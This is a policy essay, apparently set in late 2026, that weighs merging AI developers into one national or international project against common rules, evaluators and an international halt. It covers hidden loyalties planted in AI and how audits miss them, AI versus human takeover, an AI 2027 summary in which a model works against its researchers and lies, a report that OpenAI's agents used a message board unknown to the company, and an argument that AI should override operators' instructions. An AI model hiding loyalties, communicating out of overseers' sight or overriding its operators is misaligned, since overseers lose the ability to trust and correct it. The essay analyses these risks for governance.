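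*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why even a small lead might be enough. If growth accelerates quickly enough, the leader's advantage increases even when everyone follows the same path. If economic output doubles every year, a country three months ahead always has 1.19 times its rival's output (2^0.25). Suppose instead that a country's output is 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of months it has left before the formula gives infinite output. (Real growth would have to slow before then.) When the rival has *m* months left, the country three months ahead has an output of 1/(*m* − 3), which is *m*/(*m* − 3) times its rival's. That ratio is 1.14 when the rival has 24 months left, 2 at six months and 4 at four months.

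MacAskill thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could seize it first. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. An international coalition would be harder to restrain, since it could control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside. The coalition is therefore the most likely to become a world government, even though it also offers the best protection against a single national leader taking control.

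He still prefers a coalition of democracies, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. He is less worried about excluding the rest of the world. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million. If the coalition already represented several hundred million, including all 8 billion people would multiply that number by only about ten. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

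This may be a reasonable way to measure the diversity of views inside the project, but we can learn little from it about fairness to those outside. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* fears for everyone who has no voice in the leading project, given how little people in rich countries do for those in starving or war-torn ones. MacAskill would offer outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. But if his argument is right, nobody could make the project keep those promises. He says his recommendations are weakly held and are only some of the considerations that matter.

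### Whether the safeguards would hold

Someone has to enforce safeguards, and a project might become more powerful than the people who enforce them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a coalition is safer than a single democracy because its members would demand checks on each other, and because few democratic leaders want to be autocrats. If each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting unlimited power, the chance that a majority do is only 0.09%. But MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the chance is still 10% for ordinary decisions, and the allies could block only major ones.

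The allies' votes would bind the United States only while the allies had something to withhold, such as chips, machines or researchers. An AI that could design its own chips and run its own factories would make these contributions much less important. MacAskill wants the first agreement to expire after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat's did. The United States had a majority of Intelsat's votes under the interim agreement of 1964 and gave it up under the permanent one that took effect in 1973. But a satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so the United States always needed foreign partners. An AGI project might not need them by the time its agreement expired, so it would be safer to renegotiate before the project reached a set level of capability.

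*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a civilian board created by law, but the board could stop the project only if the people running the data centers obeyed it instead of the director. If the director had replaced those people with AI that obeyed only him, the board could win in court and have nobody to enforce the ruling. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* also fears that leaders worried about a coup would install allies as supervisors to ensure that any coup was carried out by someone on their side.

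The AI could provide part of the enforcement. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Unlike a safeguard that relies on people, this one could become stronger as the AI became more capable. But the board, or someone else independent of the director, would have to control those principles and check that training had instilled them.

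Preventing AI-enabled coups can also conflict with keeping AI under control. Some commenters on *AI-Enabled Coups* want AI to resist attempts to misuse it, and one suggests never building a "helpful-only" model, which follows even harmful instructions. Another objects that if AI enforced values that turned out to be terrible, people might be unable to change them. A sensible compromise would be to train AI to refuse to help with a coup but never to resist being switched off, so that it could decline to act without taking power itself.

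Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties in each new generation of AI, but these would become harder to detect as the project pulled ahead. Suppose that an audit has a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty in the first generation, and that this chance halves with each generation. If an insider plants the loyalty in the first generation and every later one inherits it, four independent audits, one per generation, have a 69% chance of finding it. If the insider waits until the third generation, the last two audits have only an 18% chance. So auditors would need to start before the project was far ahead.

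A merger would also make it harder to find good auditors, since most of the other people who understand frontier models now work for rival companies and would become part of the project. The government could lend auditors the project's own AI, but that AI might share the hidden loyalty. Auditors who kept a model trained before the merger would at least have a tool the director had never controlled. Auditors would also need a legal right to publish their findings, because an audit that only the director reads would be useless if the director was the problem.

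Under the plan for a pre-training project, several companies would adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. This would give people outside the project better AI and create businesses that would lose money and customers if the project cut them off. Everyone would notice if it did, which makes this one of the sturdier safeguards. But the project could quietly keep its best model for itself and give the companies an older one. To prevent this, the law could require the project to release each model within a few months of first using it internally, with auditors checking the dates. A model that was too dangerous to release would need an exception, and a director who wanted exclusive access would have an incentive to claim one.

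Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project's right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Without income, it would have to ask Congress for funds every year. Officials have evaded limits on funding before. In the 1980s, after Congress banned military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff secretly sent them profits from selling weapons to Iran, which came to light after a Lebanese magazine reported the sales. A project with very capable AI could hide such income better, and it might not need money for influence if legislators already relied on its models for advice.

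Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plans that seem "nearly robust enough". *AI-Enabled Coups* is somewhat more hopeful. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards but argues that a leader could not remove others alone, including government oversight and limits built into the software. Leaders also might not consider seizing power until they saw a clear opportunity. Reeves did not plan a coup when he took the job, so a rule requiring him to keep his human researchers might have been enough to prevent one.

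### Why someone might accept the danger

Keeping several companies would not guarantee that power stayed dispersed. In an interview on 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote and grow richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. In her introduction to the interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes Hadshar as doubting that checks and balances designed for human speeds will work at AI speeds. MacAskill adds that a privately developed AGI would by default obey the company's chief executive or its governing structure, and that the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. If one company was going to win anyway, a government project with a board and votes for allies could be less dangerous.

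Hadshar and Davidson grant that a merger matters less if power would become concentrated anyway, but they think governments could prevent a single company from pulling too far ahead. Governments might require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Such rules could fail, but a merger would immediately create a concentration of power that competition might never produce.

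Another reason to accept the danger is that an AI takeover might be much worse than misrule by people. Suppose a merger removed 1 percentage point of takeover risk and added 5 points of misrule risk. If misrule were a tenth as bad as a takeover, the added risk would be equivalent to half a point of takeover risk, and the merger would be worthwhile. If misrule were half as bad, the added risk would be equivalent to 2.5 points, and the merger would do more harm than good.

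In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) doubts that a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, and considers current models more patient and honest than people. According to a reply to Davidson, AI might have better values on average, but people know much less about those values. On this view, an AI that takes over has probably turned out worse than average, and because AI values could vary so widely, it might be far worse than a human dictator. The question remains open because nobody has observed the values of a superintelligent system.

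A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* extends the "tenth as bad" estimate by assuming that a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would lose all of it, and a human takeover would rule out an AI one. Under those assumptions, a human takeover would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

Someone who attempted a coup, however, would have to trust AI with great power while removing the people who might have supervised it. If the AI had a 30% chance of keeping that power for itself, the expected value of a coup would fall from 90% to 63% of the future's value (0.9 × 0.7). The coup would then be an improvement only if the chance of an AI takeover without it were above 37%. Another commenter adds that an AI that obediently hands power to the plotter is probably well aligned, so it might never have taken over. A successful coup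 would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody seized power.

### How concentrated power makes loss of control more likely

Building a hidden loyalty into AI means training it to deceive the people who test it. If the training went slightly wrong, the system might also deceive the person it was meant to serve, and no independent tester could warn them. Many of the measures that would prevent a coup, such as audits, monitoring and protection against tampering, would also help to catch AI that pursued its own goals. A leader who removed them to gain power would therefore be more exposed to such AI.

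The prospect of a world government could also restart the race that a merger was supposed to end. MacAskill expects countries outside the project to consider stealing its model weights, cutting corners on safety or attacking its data centers. These countries would have more to lose from coming second if the winner could rule them, so the project's leaders would feel more pressure to finish first.

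Even leaders with no wish to rule would be more likely to miss a mistake. Outsiders caught several of the problems at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Under a single project, they would have weaker models to investigate with and less access to the project's systems. If they still found a dangerous flaw, they would have to persuade the project to act. Today, a court can order a company to withdraw a product, and customers can switch to a competitor's. If the project had no competitors and no longer had to obey the court, only the project could correct its mistakes.

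## Common rules for several developers, with a merger held in reserve

Governments could make several developers follow the same rules without merging them, which would keep the rivals and customers who catch their mistakes. Rules can require much of what people want from a merger, such as testing models before release, guarding the weights or stopping when ordered to. A merger would also pool resources and create a single chain of command. Those may be worth having, but a government that merged its developers too early or too hastily would find the mistake hard to reverse.

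### What rules could do without a merger

Belfield's allied partnership would absorb the remaining developers only in its fourth phase. Before that, Belfield wants national regulation that tightens over time:

1. Companies notify the government before a very large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission.
2. They meet rising security standards. In 2024, no company had reached the third of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
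3. Auditors check large data centers for unreported training runs.
4. Regulators use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a model.

A company that refused would lose access to the most advanced chips. Belfield would extend the same bargain to other countries. An international agency would inspect each country's regulation, and only countries that passed could import the chips. He thinks this is workable because only one to three companies carry out many steps in the chip supply chain, while each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or scattered data centers let developers do without huge concentrations of chips.

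Common rules would help most against sudden loss of control, where the risk depends most on the least careful developer. In the earlier example of stolen weights, a common security standard achieved just over half the merger's benefit. The rules would do little about gradual loss of control, because a bank could still hand its loan decisions to a model that had passed every test.

Regulators also need to know what happens inside the companies. Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposes independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to proceed, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. A resident evaluator might have found the message board that OpenAI's agents used for months without the company's knowledge. Evaluators could also track how much AI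 work people still review, which would help guard against gradual loss of control inside the company. But a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave, so they would need a legal right to stay and to report to the government.

Amodei's second proposal, coordination on pace, resembles an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which employees of AI companies asked governments to pace development. Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. If slowing down became necessary, they would want the government to set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to be dangerous. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading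 the benefits of existing AI. They warn that this will be impossible without preparation.

Their recommendations have to meet five criteria, including that they impose little burden if automated research turns out to be harmless, and that they create no new regulatory system that people could easily misuse. These criteria are close to the idea of a hedge. But under another criterion, measures should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. Faster spread would help a hospital with too few radiologists, but it would also bring the lending software to the bank sooner. The recommendations therefore protect better against sudden loss of control than against gradual loss, and some of them might make gradual loss more likely.

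Companies cannot easily coordinate a slowdown on their own. Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and each would want proof that the others were complying. A government could solve both problems by ordering the slowdown, but only for companies subject to its laws.

### A national project compared with a global halt

The most ambitious alternative to a merger is an international halt. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divide it into two steps. Countries would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions needed to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. They could later use it to begin a "Halt", which would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, possibly decades later. The two researchers compare this with three other futures:

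| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project would also prevent misuse better than lightly regulated companies would, but it would make war more likely. The halt looks best overall, but the comparison assumes that it works. The same table in their report lists it as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". A fairer comparison would include the chance of failing to get an agreement, which is probably much higher for a halt than for a national project. The Off Switch is easier to defend by itself, since someone who doubts that AI will escape control might still want governments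 to be able to stop a dangerous model.

Most proposals for a halt would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a limit does not freeze progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. If better methods halved every year the computing power needed for a given result, after five years a developer at the limit could train a model that would once have needed 32 times the limit. Like MAGIC's limit, this one would have to keep falling, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller data centers.

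| Alternative to a merger | Against sudden loss of control | Against gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Binding safety and security standards | Raise the standard of the least careful developer | Little, unless regulators of banks and hospitals add their own rules |
| Evaluators inside companies | May notice danger early | Can track human review inside the laboratory |
| Coordinated slowdown | Gives safety research time to catch up | Delays new systems, but existing ones keep spreading |
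| Verified international halt | Strong while it holds | Limits future delegation, but does not reverse what has already happened |

Supporters of a merger can reasonably reply that a regulator has to write rules in advance, which companies will look for ways around, while the director of a single project can deal with a danger that no rule covers. The project would employ the experts whom a regulator struggles to hire. It could also pool every developer's chips, which common rules cannot do, and this might give the leading country more time before a rival caught up. The flexibility argument is less convincing after June 2026, when the government used powers it already had to shut off Anthropic's Fable in an evening. Pooling chips to extend the lead is the strongest remaining reason for a national merger, and it is also the part of the plan most likely to alarm China.

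### What governments had done by December 2026

The American government had mostly relied on promises. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, maintain a team that checks whether the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the results are hard to compare.

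CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Their board committees would "aim to" meet by the January date. The deadlines let the public see which companies miss them, but there is no legal penalty for doing so.

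Binding rules might come from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, by February 1, 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. If the 120 days started then, the report would be due in mid-February.

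The report is to cover standards for advanced models, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times, which doesn't list a merger among the topics. The charter also proposes considering whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton says in MeriTalk (2026) that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that reporting incidents is a central priority. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Her objection is reasonable, because a later president could drop anything that rests only on the current president's authority.

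Bills introduced in Congress would go further. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover models that are never released. These bills would cover the automated research that ordinary product rules miss.

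*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, which might help contain an escaped system but does not limit what either country builds.

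The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips on November 16, two days before the summit of Pacific leaders where the two men met.

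| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | First deadlines on December 31 | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Report due in February 2027 | No, it only makes recommendations |
| Federal reporting bills | Introduced in Congress | Yes, if they become law |
| US-China dialogue and warning channel | Agreed | No |
| Human control of military AI | Agreed orally | No |
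| Limits on chip exports to China | Tightened in November | Yes |
| Justice Department AI task force | Announced in November | Yes, against people who misuse AI |

*The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes how the Justice Department's group coordinates cases against foreign agents, criminals and companies that use AI unlawfully. At the federal level, the new enforceable steps mostly restricted China and lawbreakers, while the government relied on promises from American developers. The main exception was the June order against Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union had their own laws. None of the federal or international steps dealt with how much authority ordinary institutions hand to AI.

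### Why waiting has value, and when it stops

A government can tighten a rule this year and relax it next year. A merger is much harder to reverse, because the rival companies would be gone, with their staff and chips absorbed into the project. The United States sued to break up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1974, and the breakup took effect only in 1984. The government didn't own AT&T, so the breakup didn't require it to give up its own power, as dividing its own AI project would.

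Waiting therefore has value if it brings better evidence about which danger is coming. With the earlier invented figures, including 4 points of misrule, a merger cuts risk by 6 percentage points in the sudden world and adds 9 in the gradual one. The government can choose among three policies:

- An early merger happens now, whichever world it is.
- A triggered merger happens only after a warning sign chosen in advance, such as a model that resists shutdown. Suppose the sign appears in time in 80% of sudden worlds, and appears falsely in 10% of gradual ones.
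- A late merger happens during the emergency, without preparation. Suppose it removes 5 points of risk in the sudden world instead of 10, and adds 6 points of misrule because nobody has time to set up a board or auditors.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Expected change in risk if the sudden world has a 50% chance | If it has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Early merger | +1.5 points | −3 points |
| Triggered merger | −2 points | −3.7 points |
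| Late merger | +0.5 points | +0.8 points |

The triggered merger does best in both columns, and the late one is worse than never merging. But this result depends on how reliable the warning is. For someone who gives the sudden world an 80% probability, an early merger is better than a triggered one if the warning arrives in time less than about 66% of the time. At a 90% probability, that threshold rises to about 85%. Someone who expects a sudden loss of control and doubts that anyone will notice it coming therefore has a consistent reason to merge now.

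The calculation overstates the value of waiting in one respect, because the option to merge may not stay open. The companies will probably become more expensive to buy and more useful to the government, and a ministry that relies on a company's AI may be reluctant to seize the company. An early merger would also leave years to train inspectors and correct bad rules. But officials who merged the companies now might design the project around current technology, and a national merger could provoke China into a crash program long before any emergency.

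A merger trigger also does nothing to prevent gradual loss of control, so a government that set one would still need rules now for banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI.

### The merger in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes a triggered merger. The leading American developer, "OpenBrain", is only a couple of months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their warning to the press. In the story's "race" ending, the company carries on and AI eventually kills everyone. In its "slowdown" ending, a committee of company executives and government officials restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who help catch it lying. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older systems that people understand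 better.

The president then uses the Defense Production Act to end the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, which helps the United States slow down without losing its lead. The enlarged project builds a series of safer systems, and the United States later reaches an agreement with China.

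The merger comes late in this scenario but isn't wholly improvised, because the government already has officials on the committee and the law it needs already exists. The problem comes to light only because some researchers notice it and one of them goes public, so the scenario depends more on monitoring and whistleblowers than on the merger. The merger itself adds computing power, but slowing down and inviting outsiders in would have been possible without taking over the other five companies.

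The story also shows the danger of such a merger. The technical work succeeds, but a handful of people on the committee end up controlling superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that they do not endorse many of the choices in this ending and that its technical assumptions are optimistic. A scenario cannot show that a real merger would go as well, but it can help identify what has to be ready beforehand.

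Announcing a plan to merge developers in an emergency could give each company another reason to get ahead, if companies expected the government to hand everything to whichever one was leading at the time. A law could reduce that incentive by promising the trailing companies a fair price and having an independent board choose who runs the project, instead of giving it to the company with the top-ranked model.

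### A global project as a way out of a halt

In Finke's paper, the merger comes after a halt. He asks when countries that had agreed to limit training should raise the limit, and he surveys earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them says what success would end the treaty, and they mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

He considers seven kinds of conditions for relaxing an AI limit, and one is the creation of a global AI project. The project would move ahead cautiously while everyone else stayed under the original limit. He rates this condition high on ease of verification, because members would know whether the project existed. He rates it medium on whether it would show that the danger had fallen, since creating an organization doesn't make AI safe and the organization would still have to decide when to proceed. He rates it low on precedent and on sovereignty,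 because the project might become more powerful than any of its members. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could also keep the limit in force by staying out.

Finke himself recommends an agreement that does not depend on a global project. It would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period Finke bases on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center.

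Merging after a halt has a large advantage over merging first, because no rival would be close behind. The founders could spend years on voting rules and inspections, and the project would have less reason to hurry when it opened. But getting the United States and China to accept limits that each can verify is the hardest part of a halt, just as it is the hardest part of a global project.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

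Governments have tried once to put a dangerous new technology under a single international owner. In March 1946, a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. They thought inspectors could not reliably police national programs, but that if the authority alone could run such plants, the existence of any national plant would be a warning.

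The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterward, and it insisted on keeping its veto. In December, a UN commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

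The two sides disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither side's conduct built trust. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini in July while the talks continued, and Stalin already had a bomb program that he did not intend to abandon, so better terms might not have saved the plan.

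The same problem of who acts first would arise with AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. A global project that began by freezing everyone else's work would preserve that lead, and China would have to trust an organization in which, under MacAskill's plan, the United States held 52% of the votes. If the United States shared its models first, it would give up the lead before seeing whether China complied. Tightening chip controls days before a summit on cooperation looks to Beijing rather like testing bombs during disarmament talks, though Washington may consider it ordinary caution.

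Some conditions are better than in 1946. Both countries already have advanced AI, so neither would give up a monopoly or accept permanent exclusion. Each side also has a selfish reason to be careful, because an AI, unlike a bomb, could escape the control of the country that built it and endanger that country. Other conditions are worse. Someone can copy model weights onto a few drives, so they are harder to monitor than bombs and uranium plants. AI also already earns private companies a great deal of money.

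The approach that eventually worked for nuclear technology was closer to common rules than to a merger. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries kept their own reactors and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them. Finke attributes their willingness to a strong belief in the danger, which the Cuban missile crisis had made vivid. This precedent is encouraging for inspection, with two large reservations. The treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech, and it let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it.

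### Preparations that help with or without a merger

Governments could begin by giving one office the legal power to stop training, internal use or release at any developer. Each stop order should expire after a few weeks unless an independent board renews it, and the office should have to give its reasons. Anthropic complained that it received none in June. If a merger came later, the office could still lawfully stop the project from outside, provided it didn't report to the project's director.

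Incident reports, whistleblower protection and verification technology are also worth having in both cases. Fist and colleagues want to speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other can still make agreements. A register of advanced chips would help a regulator find secret training runs, treaty inspectors check a limit, and a merged project identify the chips it had to bring in. The register could also make a seizure easier, so the law should specify who may use it and for what.

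To slow the gradual erosion of oversight, regulators could extend the drill suggested for the bank to hospitals and public agencies, and require all of them to report how often people overrule their AI. Neither measure needs a treaty or a merger.

The merger needs a draft law, written before a crisis. It should define the warning sign, say who confirms it, set up the board and auditors before any chips change hands, and end the merger after a fixed period unless the legislature votes to continue it. Publishing the draft might worry China, so it should also offer terms on which other countries could inspect or join the project. The government should also require each company to leave a sealed copy of its last independent model with a court or another body that the project does not control. These copies would help auditors and give the companies a starting point if the merger ended.
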